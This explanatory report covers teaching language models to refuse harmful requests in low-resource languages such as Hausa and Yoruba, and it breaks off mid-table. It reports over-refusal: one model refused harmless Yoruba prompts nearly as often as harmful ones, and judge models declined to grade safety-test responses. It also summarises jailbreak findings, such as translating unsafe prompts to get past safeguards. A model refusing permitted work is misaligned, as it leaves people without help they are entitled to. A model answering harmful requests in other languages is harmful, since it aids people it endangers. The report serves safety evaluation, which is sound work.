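# Teaching models to refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages with large, loosely filtered data

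## What refusal training is, and why it falls short where text is scarce

In refusal training, engineers teach a large language model (a program that generates text) to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a burglary or with making a poison. Most of this training is in English and a few other widely written languages. A model that declines a dangerous request in English may therefore answer the same request in Hausa or Yoruba, or reply with nonsense.

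The obvious remedy is more training data in those languages, but text that a competent speaker has checked is scarce and costs money. Unchecked text is much easier to get. Developers who want a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa have to decide whether a large amount of poorly checked text is enough, or whether they need a small amount checked by hand.

### How a model learns to refuse

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, most of it from the web. It learns grammar, facts and the conventions of different kinds of writing because they all help prediction. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question about picking locks, it may continue with an answer, more questions, or an argument from a hobbyists' forum, depending on what its training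 text makes likely. Pretraining has no separate reward for declining, so a base model refuses only if something in the text makes a refusal a likely continuation.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model further on prompts paired with the responses they want. To teach refusal, they pair harmful requests with polite refusals. The model still learns to predict the next piece of text, but now from these examples. It learns their wording as well as the decision to decline, so if the examples are in clumsy Hausa, the model's Hausa refusals will probably be clumsy too.

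Preference training often follows. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one, such as a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, applied both SFT and DPO to Hausa. They note that DPO doesn't need a reward model, which is a separate network that scores responses.

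Suppose somebody asks a model how to get into a neighbour's house at night without waking anyone. The model might refuse by saying, "I can't help with entering someone's home. If you're worried about your neighbour, the police can check on them." A harmful answer would explain the locks, tools and timing. A garbled response might be the word for "house" repeated forty times, an unrelated recipe, or a fluent paragraph in Indonesian when the question was in Hausa.

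Neither a garbled response nor a refusal helps the would-be burglar, so a crude tally counts both as safe. For training, however, a refusal is a response that declines in language the reader can understand. Garbled, off-topic or wrong-language output is incidental non-assistance, meaning that the model failed to help but nobody can tell from the output what it would have done with a better command of the language. Lemofouet and colleagues found an extreme case in which an untuned model looked perfectly safe in Hausa, mostly because it wrote Hausa so badly.

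### Which languages are low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. These cut-offs are a convention, but anyone can recount the shares as the archive grows.

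Low-resource languages include some of the world's big languages as well as small ones. Schlaepfer (2026) points out in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* that a language can have many speakers but hardly any digitized data. Hausa, the standard example, is spoken by more than 200 million people across West Africa, and researchers still treat it as low-resource. By contrast, Kanepajs and colleagues count only 2.2 million people in the European Union whose first mother tongue is one of the Union's low-resource official languages.

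The shortage is severe even in collections built to be multilingual. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) examined FineWeb2, a pretraining collection of over 4 billion web documents in languages other than English. Russian accounts for 13.3% of the documents and all African languages together for less than 0.5%, with Moroccan Arabic and Afrikaans the largest contributors. Wikipedia is only slightly better. African languages have 53 of its 341 active editions and under 5% of its articles.

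Safety examples are even scarcer than raw text in these languages. People produce raw text whenever they write online, but refusal training needs prompts and responses that somebody has labelled or written for the purpose. Schlaepfer writes that annotated data for alignment in general is harder to find in these languages than the unlabelled text used for pretraining.

### Two meanings of "loosely filtered"

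Because of these two shortages, "loosely filtered text" can mean two quite different materials, and people who argue about data quality do not always say which they mean.

One kind of large, loosely filtered data is raw web text for pretraining. A developer short of Hausa text can keep more of it by relaxing the filters that normally remove spam, near-duplicates, pages in the wrong language and badly machine-translated pages. Although this text wasn't written to teach refusal, a model might still learn to refuse from it, either because it happens to contain people declining and warning, or because a better grasp of Hausa lets refusal habits from English carry over. But the model could also get better at understanding and writing Hausa without getting better at judging when to decline, in which case it could give harmful answers where it previously gave garbled ones.

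The other material is a set of machine-translated safety examples for fine-tuning. Developers translate an English collection of harmful prompts with good and bad responses, then train on the uncorrected output. Some papers call these examples "silver" and those corrected by a speaker of the language "gold". Every example is at least about refusal, but the translation may have distorted it. Lemofouet and colleagues observe that machine translation tends to soften harmful language, so a vicious request can become a mild one in Hausa. The question is whether training on enough examples can make up for such errors.

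Findings about web text don't carry over to translated safety examples, or vice versa. Uncorrected translated refusals could work well in fine-tuning even if training on raw web text produces no refusals at all. Similarly, evidence that strict filtering of web text is wasteful would not show whether translators should correct safety examples.

### How large the gap is

The best-known figure is now dated. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach bypassed GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time with unsafe prompts in low-resource languages, compared with under 1% in English, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts.

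Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, ran a much broader test, covering ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone counts only the prompts that a model answered safely in English, and measures what share of them get an unsafe answer after translation. This separates failures linked to language from harmful answers the model would also give in English. For example, suppose a model gets 200 harmful prompts and answers 20 of them harmfully in English. Those 20 are excluded, and if 45 of the remaining 180 get a harmful answer in Zulu, the failure rate for Zulu is 45 out of 180, or 25%.

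On this measure, mean failure rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Even at the lower end, models gave unsafe answers to more than one in five translated prompts that they had handled safely in English.

The failures concentrate in certain language families, and the ten models broadly agree on which. Migone warns that poor translation confounds this result, since those families may stand out because the translations into them were bad. In a smaller test, Kanepajs and colleagues rechecked 19 supposedly harmful prompts that models had accepted in Latvian and found that translation had made 2 of them harmless, so harmless answers had been counted as safety failures. The differences between models are stronger evidence because they remained under every control that Migone applied. If all ten models received the same translations, bad translation alone could hardly explain those differences.

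The same data don't support a ranking of the models, though. Migone estimated the conditional failure rate in three ways from the same responses, and nine of the ten models changed rank. An analyst might, for example, compare each model on the prompts it handled safely in English, or compare all the models only on prompts that all ten handled safely. Both choices are defensible, but they give each model's failure rate a different denominator. A buyer who used such a ranking to choose between two models would be relying partly on the analyst's choice of prompts.

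Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), the company's own account of what appears to be the same data, describes 14 categories of harm, over 210,000 outputs, an automated grader, and machine translation with human checks on a sample. If the data are the same, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test prompts would be mostly uncorrected translations, with the same weakness as the cheap training examples.

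Unsafe-answer rates (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer) depend heavily on the model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports these rates for eight open models on translated prompts from a public test set called WildGuard. Three of the models show the spread.

| Prompt language | Qwen-27B | Olmo-32B | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 4.1% | 11.9% |
| Albanian | 0.3% | 17.6% | 5.1% |
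| Bengali | 0.3% | 15.6% | 6.8% |
| Czech | 0.2% | 11.3% | 1.7% |
| Amharic | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

Olmo follows the familiar pattern in most rows. Llama shows the opposite pattern, doing worse in English than in any of the other four languages, while Qwen hardly fails in any language. The Amharic rates need careful reading because, when a model produces a lot of broken output, its rate is based on fewer responses, and those are not a random sample. Apertus-70B, another of the eight models, gets stuck in loops on most Amharic prompts, so its Amharic rate covers only the minority of prompts for which it produced a usable response.

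Other tests have found patterns like Llama's. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. In 2024, Kanepajs and colleagues gave five leading models 100 harmful prompts in each of the 24 official EU languages. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted significantly more harmful prompts in languages with a smaller share of the web, but the researchers found no significant relation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 405B.

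Some of the low harm rates measured in low-resource languages are probably due to models not understanding the prompts. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), three open models refused none of the Yoruba prompts, although they refused a significant proportion of the English ones. The paper attributes much of the low measured harm in Yoruba to poor understanding. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, understood the prompts well and still gave few harmful answers in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

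Where models do understand the language, the gap can be modest but still hard to dismiss. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, with 75 harmful prompts per language. The model gave no unsafe answers in English. Across five other languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts, or 9.3%. Chance would produce a difference this large about once in 800 tries. The rate is far below the 79% from 2023, though the model and the prompts also differ. Refusal rates can be low even where few answers are harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports an average refusal rate of 43.9% on harmful prompts in six low-resource languages.

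A gap is therefore common, though some models do not have one. Its size varies, so developers have to measure it for each model and language.

### How little research covers these languages

Few people have measured this. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) surveyed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that the lead of English-only papers over the rest grew from 5 papers to 83. Even Chinese, which has an enormous supply of text, got about a tenth as much attention as English.

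*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review restricted to multilingual and low-resource work. The reviewers' searches returned about 1,500 records. Removing duplicates left 1,300, a keyword and date filter reduced those to 242, and screening by a language model left 70, of which the reviewers kept 50. Those 50 studies cover training methods, attacks, benchmarks and the transfer of safety between languages, so only a fraction are relevant to how clean refusal data must be. The reviewers also found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for other multilingual regions.

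Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026 in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* and found them largely designed for English-dominant settings. Coverage is improving in places. In July 2026 a public contest produced 4,216 safety tests in eight African languages, 21.6% of them in Hausa, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, though the organisers published no results for any model.

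Developers disclose little about their training. Of 20 widely multilingual models that *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* examined, only 5 came with a report of safety training in more than one language. When a model refuses harmful requests in Amharic, outsiders usually cannot tell whether its developer translated safety examples into Amharic, gathered more Amharic web text, or did neither and the refusals carried over from English.

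## Measuring refusal in a language the model writes badly

A team that wants better refusals in Hausa first has to count the refusals the model already gives, without including garbled text. The untuned model that Lemofouet and colleagues tested scored 100% on harmful Hausa prompts, so by that measure training could not improve it. Counting garbled text as safe can also make useful training look like a mistake, because the score falls whenever better Hausa turns some of that text into harmful answers.

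### Four rates and two counting rules

The Hausa study uses four formulas, which cover most of what other studies report:

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmful prompts refused}}{\text{all harmful prompts}}$$

$$\text{false refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless prompts wrongly refused}}{\text{all harmless prompts}}$$

$$\text{helpfulness rate} = \frac{\text{helpful answers} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{partial answers}}{\text{all harmless prompts}}$$

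$$\text{quality score} = \frac{\text{high-quality responses} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{medium-quality responses}}{\text{all responses}}$$

Partial answers count as half in the helpfulness rate, so a model that gives 80 helpful and 60 partial answers to 200 harmless prompts scores (80 + 30) / 200, or 55%. For the quality score, a grader rates the language of each response. A medium rating means the Hausa is understandable but awkward, and a low rating means the output is incoherent, empty or entirely in the wrong language.

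The formulas don't define refusal. A strict rule counts only responses that decline in language a reader can understand, while a lenient rule counts any response that isn't harmful. Suppose a team gives a model 100 harmful Hausa prompts before and after some training, and a Hausa speaker sorts the responses. A harmless answer here engages with the request but gives no dangerous help, such as explaining how to call a locksmith when asked how to get into a neighbour's house unheard.

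| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 30 | 60 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless answers | 15 | 10 |
| Garble | 45 | 10 |
| Refusal rate, lenient rule | 90% | 80% |
| Refusal rate, strict rule | 30% | 60% |

The training looks harmful under the lenient rule and successful under the strict one because it doubled both the refusal rate and the rate of harmful answers. Most of the extra harmful answers come from the model writing better Hausa rather than from worse judgement, since the harmful share of responses that make sense rose only from 10 in 55 (18%) to 20 in 90 (22%). But those extra answers still help burglars, so a team needs the unsafe-answer rate as well as the strict refusal rate.

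Lemofouet and colleagues used the lenient rule. They left out the unsafe-answer rate because under that rule it is 100% minus the refusal rate. Their judge (a language model that grades responses, here Google's Gemini) had to reply with one word, SAFE or UNSAFE, and garbled text fits neither description. When they asked the untuned model in Hausa how to steal candles from a particular shop, it rambled about the shop. They note in the paper that this response contains no refusal, but it must have counted as one because the refusal rate was 100%.

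*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* counted only refusals and got 28.8% for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, across six other low-resource languages. The languages, prompts and judge also differ, so the counting rule may not explain the whole gap. Rescoring the Hausa responses by counting only refusals would show how much of the gap the rule explains.

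Even a strict refusal rate on harmful prompts can mislead unless it is compared with the rate on harmless ones. In English, this model refused 89.5% of harmful prompts and 0.4% of harmless ones. In Yoruba, the figures were 43.5% and 39.8%. The model was refusing Yoruba prompts almost regardless of the request, though the 43.5% alone might look like a partly working safeguard. In Amharic, it refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones (5.4% against 4.4%).

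Readers can also check whether published rates are consistent with each other. If every answer to a harmless prompt is labelled helpful, partial or a false refusal, then every answer that isn't a false refusal earns at least half credit towards the helpfulness rate. The untuned Hausa model has a false refusal rate of 9.6%, so its helpfulness rate should be at least 45.2%, but Lemofouet and colleagues report 25.6%. Either some responses fell outside the three labels, or the researchers calculated the two rates differently. Publishing the raw counts would clear this up.

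### Models that look safer because they fail

Garbled output can reverse a comparison between models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models on harmful requests that came with a link to a web page containing the harmful help. Each model could fetch the page before answering. In four small open models, the share of harmful answers after fetching fell from 64.3% for English requests to an average of 52.7% for requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. In four closed commercial models, it rose from 46.5% to 60.7%.

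The small models' harm rate was lower outside English, but the drop came mainly from requests they didn't understand. The researchers also required these models to answer in Chinese or Hindi, and an automated grader sorted a sample of the non-harmful responses. It classified only 40.0% as genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the models either said they had trouble with the language or failed to give a usable answer. Chinese and Hindi have far more text online than Hausa, so this problem isn't confined to low-resource languages.

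### AfriGuard

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) makes incidental non-assistance a separate category. Its dataset, released in October 2026, has about 2,000 prompts in each of ten languages (Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu), all with English versions.

The researchers first had Grok 3, an xAI model, write roughly 500 scenarios per language in English, each for a given country and type of harm. They chose Grok 3 partly because safety mechanisms in some other models blocked sensitive topics. Grok 3 then wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario. One Swahili scenario concerns fraudsters who pose as aid agencies for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A safe prompt asks how to register a charity there, and an unsafe one asks for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency. Because the prompts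 share a setting, a model can't do well by refusing everything that mentions refugees.

Three native speakers per language rated the scenarios and labelled each prompt safe or unsafe, and reviewers corrected Google's translations of the prompts and responses. The speakers found nearly all the scenarios plausible, except in Wolof, where they found about 85% plausible. All three speakers agreed on 98.8% of the safe/unsafe labels on average, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers asked them to review their work where agreement was low. The prompts are still corrected translations of one model's English, so they may differ from what a Wolof speaker would type.

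To test models, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judge 2,500 responses from each. It scored how well a response handled risk, how well it understood the local culture and how well it used the language, all rescaled to run from 0 to 100. These are the safety and language scores for five of the ten models:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
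|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Every model does worse in African languages, and the models that write them worst have the lowest safety scores, partly because of the grading rules. The judge is instructed to give a low score to a response that avoids harm only because it is incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language, since such a response shows no safety handling. Llama's lower score in African languages (32.2, down from 76.0) may therefore mostly reflect garbled text, which the researchers found often, rather than far more dangerous help. The scores also pool safe and unsafe prompts, so a useless reply to a harmless question lowers the safety score too.

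For this reason the judge also labels each response as appropriate help, appropriate refusal or redirection, incidental non-assistance, harmful assistance, unjustified refusal, or unclear. Counts of these labels are close to what a team needs, because a single safety score can't show whether a model is dangerous or merely incoherent, and the two problems call for different training data.

The researchers then fine-tuned several small models on 46,306 examples. One version used plain pairs of prompt and response. A structured version also trained the model to state whether the prompt was safe, and which category of risk it fell into, before responding. For two of the models, the judge's scores in African languages changed as follows:

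| Model and training | Safety | Language quality | Cultural understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, untuned | 50.5 | 39.4 | 58.2 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, plain | 73.9 | 55.0 | 47.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, structured | 38.5 | 19.1 | 32.9 |
| Tiny Aya Earth, untuned | 50.3 | 35.3 | 44.0 |
| Tiny Aya Earth, plain | 68.7 | 47.3 | 43.8 |
| Tiny Aya Earth, structured | 66.4 | 46.0 | 42.6 |

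Plain examples helped both models. Fewer responses failed to help only by accident, more properly refused or redirected the user, and the language improved. A lenient refusal rate would have missed both changes. However, AfriqueQwen lost about 10 points on cultural understanding. The structured format worked nearly as well for Tiny Aya but badly damaged AfriqueQwen, even in English.

This experiment doesn't show whether the native speakers' corrections mattered. The training examples mix the checked AfriGuard data with AfriGuard-XL, a synthetic English extension that no human annotated, and the researchers left comparing the two for later work.

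### Refusal detectors

A judge like GPT-5.6 Sol costs money for every response, so Azime and colleagues also trained a small refusal detector that anyone can run. It takes a prompt and a response and labels the response as a refusal or not. The detector scored over 90 on F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are refusals with the share of refusals it flags. An existing multilingual detector, which had no specific training in African languages, scored under 70. It also cuts off long responses because it reads only 512 tokens (word fragments).

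Those scores may not carry over to real model outputs. In the training data, every unsafe prompt comes with a refusal and every safe prompt with an answer, so a detector could do well by recognising harmful prompts and ignoring the response. The AfriGuard test data has the same pairing, so it can't reveal this shortcut. A detector that used the shortcut would label a detailed answer to a phishing request as a refusal. The detector also has no label for garbled responses. Before relying on it, a team should test it on harmful answers and on garbled ones.

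Keyword matching takes even less effort but is much worse. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in four West African languages and looked for English phrases such as "I can't" and "unable to provide". Faruna acknowledges that the classifier would record a polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance, because it contains none of these phrases. The classifier also treats any output under 20 words as a likely refusal. By this measure, the refusal rate fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in the four languages.

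The design makes that fall hard to interpret. The English prompts were blunt, while the others framed the request as role-play, folklore or history, so wording changed along with language. Each language also had only 14 prompts. If a model refuses 7 of 14, its true refusal rate could plausibly lie between 27% and 73%, a range that covers all four reported rates. The reported summary measure also doesn't match its definition. Faruna defines it as the proportion of English refusals lost, which is 0.61 for Igala, where the refusal rate was 35% compared with 90% in English. The reported 0.55 is the difference between those two rates.

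### How far to trust an LLM judge

Some models used as judges block the text that a safety test needs them to grade. Azime and colleagues tried three judges on AfriGuard and retried each blocked judgement up to three times. On unsafe prompts in African languages, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 still returned no judgement in 70.8% of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 36.3%. They chose GPT-5.6 Sol because it failed in only 0.1% of cases.

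Gemini failed on only 5.2% of the unsafe prompts in English. A team that dropped Gemini's failures would be comparing nearly all the English results with under two-thirds of the African ones. The missing results are probably not a random sample. If 20 of 100 responses are harmful, and the judge blocks 10 of those 20 and no others, the measured unsafe-answer rate is 10 out of 90, or 11%, when the true rate is 20%.

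When judges do return a verdict, people mostly agree with it:

| Study | What people checked | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Azime and colleagues | 450 judgements of behaviour in each of three languages | Amharic 92%, Swahili 96%, Yoruba 90% |
| *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* | 600 responses in low-resource languages | 92.5% |
| *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* | 300 responses across ten languages | 93.2% and 96.6%, for two evaluators |
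| Nawal and colleagues | 400 responses per language, on a five-point scale | English 85%, Chinese 81%, Hindi 78% |

These percentages overstate how reliably the judge identifies refusals. In the 600-response audit, 92.5% agreement means 45 disagreements, and the judge's F1 of 0.835 for refusals implies that judge and human agreed on only about 114 refusals. Most of the sample was easy cases that neither labelled a refusal. The judge also wrongly labelled responses as refusals more often than it missed real ones, so the refusal rates from that study are probably somewhat high.

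How people checked the judge's labels also matters. The AfriGuard reviewers accepted or rejected labels the judge had already given, which is easier than labelling blind. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, native speakers evaluated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali responses, but evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other non-English languages. Agreement was perfect in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, which they read in translation, and clearly lower in the three languages with native speakers. With only 30 responses per language, this difference may be chance. But machine translation can turn clumsy Swahili into clean English, which hides the clumsiness from the evaluator and from anyone reading the audit.

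Nawal and colleagues had no human labels for their lower-resource languages. They compared the judge's labels on the original responses with its labels on English translations, and found 72.4% to 94.7% agreement. This tests whether the judge labels both versions the same way, but the judge could be wrong on both.

Guard models, the classifiers developers use to filter prompts and responses, don't look like a better option. Azime and colleagues tested several on labeling AfriGuard prompts as safe or unsafe, and nearly half had F1 scores of 53.1 or lower.

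One approach avoids grading free text altogether. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured whether six models side with a user's harmful or biased opinion in 38 languages. They wrote two fixed responses to each prompt, one agreeing and one declining or disagreeing. They then computed how probable each model found each response, averaging over its tokens so that length didn't matter:

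$$\text{score} = \frac{\log P(w_1) + \log P(w_2) + \dots + \log P(w_n)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $P(w_k)$ is the probability the model assigns to the $k$-th token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The response with the higher score counts as the model's preference. All six models preferred agreement more often in languages with almost no instruction data than in high-resource ones, by 11 to 36 percentage points.

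If refusals replaced disagreements, this method could reveal a preference for declining even in a model that can't yet write a sentence of Hausa. It wouldn't show what responses Hausa speakers receive, though, and a response can score higher just because its wording is more common. It works better as a supplement to counting real responses than as a replacement.

### Separating the model from the prompt

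Even with perfect labels, an unsafe-answer rate mixes several causes. The model may be weak everywhere, the language may be hard for all models, or particular prompts may have come out strangely in translation. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* separates these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the students are language models and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

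$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 50%. The rest of the formula sets the model's robustness against the difficulty of the prompt:

- $\theta_j$ is the model's general robustness, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for the language.
- $\beta_i$ is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
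- $\gamma_L$ is the extra difficulty of the language for every model and prompt.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is whatever extra difficulty this prompt has in this language.
- $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones.

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero. If a model has robustness 2, a prompt has difficulty 0, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0 in Swahili too, the chance of a safe response in English is $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. If Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty, the chance falls to 82%. If the prompt also has a Swahili gap of 2, the chance falls to 38%. A plain average would combine this second drop with the effect of the language, although it comes from only one prompt.

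The data alone can't fully separate a hard language from a set of prompts that all happen to be hard in it. The researchers therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their gaps near zero. For the other prompts, they used a statistical assumption that shrinks each gap towards zero unless there is strong evidence for a larger one. When they hid all the results for one language, the fitted model still ranked a safe response above an unsafe one about 87.5% of the time.

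They applied this to 315 prompts in each of ten languages, with ten responses per prompt from each of 61 model configurations, for a total of about 1.9 million responses. Sampling each prompt repeatedly is useful because models were less consistent in low-resource languages, often answering the same prompt safely on one try and unsafely on another.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The configurations aren't independent, because they are 16 models run at up to four sampling settings each. The 22 consist of all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. With one configuration per model, the count was 6 of 16, about the same share. The pattern also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on another set of prompts.

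The Grok models gave harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, a gap that poor comprehension of Bengali might explain. To check, the researchers had a smaller model flag responses that showed a failure to understand the language. It flagged 2.2% of responses, and removing them changed each unsafe-answer rate by less than a percentage point. The English rate remained 6 to 9 points higher than the rates in the low-resource languages. The check would miss a fluent answer to a misread question, but Grok's lower harm rates outside English are probably mostly real.

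The study's main analysis also drops incoherent and missing responses instead of counting them as safe or unsafe. This had little effect because they made up only 0.7% of the data, but doing the same with a small open model that writes Hausa badly could remove half the responses.

The gaps specific to prompt and language were useful for finding faulty test prompts. The largest gap was for a request to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm. A native speaker found that the Bengali version asked how to warm the car up, so models that answered a harmless question had been marked as unsafe. In another Bengali prompt, a question about selling drugs to children had become one about selling medicine. Such errors were rare, and translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps, but the worst translations produced some of the largest gaps. Prompts unrelated to safety also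 change difficulty in translation. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that 69% of the questions on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, shifted significantly in difficulty between English and Swahili.

### A minimum set of measurements for a small team

A small team can't fit an item response model, which needs results from many systems. It can still measure enough to tell whether its training data helped:

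- About 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in the target language, in pairs that share a setting, along with their English versions. A speaker should confirm that the harmful ones are still harmful after translation. With 200 prompts, a measured rate of 50% is uncertain by about 7 points either way.
- Counts of refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and garble on the harmful prompts. On the harmless prompts, the counts are helpful answers, partial answers, false refusals and garble. Each set should add up to the number of prompts, with any failed judgements listed separately.
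- A quality score for the refusals alone, so that clumsy refusals don't hide behind fluent answers to something else.
- Labels from a speaker who hasn't seen the judge's verdicts. At a minute per response, 400 responses before training and 400 after take about 13 hours, so for one language the speaker could replace the judge altogether.
- The same prompts and sampling settings before and after training, with several responses to at least some of the prompts.

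The team should also read the prompts that the model handles safely in English but not in the target language, since mistranslations will tend to be concentrated among them. It should then compare the counts of garbled answers, harmful answers and refusals before and after training. If garbled answers fall and harmful answers rise as fast as refusals, the training has mostly improved the model's Hausa rather than taught it to refuse harmful requests.

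## Checking whether the model recognises harm in the target language

Counting refusals shows how often a model fails to decline harmful Hausa requests, but not why. The model may recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway, or it may not understand the request well enough to tell. In the first case, developers may need only a few safety examples to connect that recognition with the refusals the model already gives in English. In the second, the model has to learn more Hausa first, probably from raw text. Refusal examples alone would mostly teach it to decline Hausa prompts without distinguishing harmful ones from harmless ones.

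The model's answers often can't settle which failure has occurred, but developers who have access to its internal workings can look there.

### The harmfulness direction

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Qwen2.5-7B uses 3,584 numbers per token. To find out how a layer represents harm, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, record the activations at the last token, and average them for each group. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two averages, divided by its own length:

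$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_H$ is the average for harmful prompts and $\mu_N$ the average for harmless ones. A prompt's harmfulness score is the projection of its activations $h(x)$ onto this direction:

$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

Two numbers per prompt are enough to show how this works. Suppose English harmless prompts average (1, 1) and harmful ones average (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmless score is then 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and the average harmful score is 2.4 + 4 = 6.4. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever a score is above 4. (Real models have no such explicit cut-off, but they do refuse more often as the score rises.) Four Hausa prompts might come out like this:

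| Hausa prompt | Activations | Score | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first | (2, 2) | 2.8 | No |
| Harmful, second | (1, 3) | 3.0 | No |
| Harmless, first | (1, 0) | 0.6 | No |
| Harmless, second | (0, 1) | 0.8 | No |

The model refuses neither harmful prompt, even though both score well above the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 2 would classify all four correctly. If all four had scored about 0.7, no threshold would separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

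Researchers usually measure this separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The four Hausa prompts have an AUC of 1 and a refusal rate of 0%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if every score falls by the same amount.

### Harm that models recognise but do not refuse

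*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, from June 2026, reports this pattern in three open models across 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers computed a single harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the low-resource languages where it was lowest. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower, as in the Hausa example.

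To test whether the lower scores affected refusals, the researchers added the direction to the models' activations in increasing amounts. Refusals rose in the low-resource languages, but peaked at larger amounts than in high-resource ones. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the score changed the behaviour.

They then built a repair that leaves the model's weights alone. A small classifier, trained on activations from high-resource languages, labels each prompt harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, the method adds the harmfulness direction before the model answers. It also adjusts the other prompts to limit false refusals. The researchers ran it first with no examples from the target language, and then with 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones to recalibrate the classifier. They measured selectivity, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal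 rate on harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. These are the averages over six low-resource languages, in percentage points:

| Model | Unmodified | Repair without target-language examples | Repair with 32 of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
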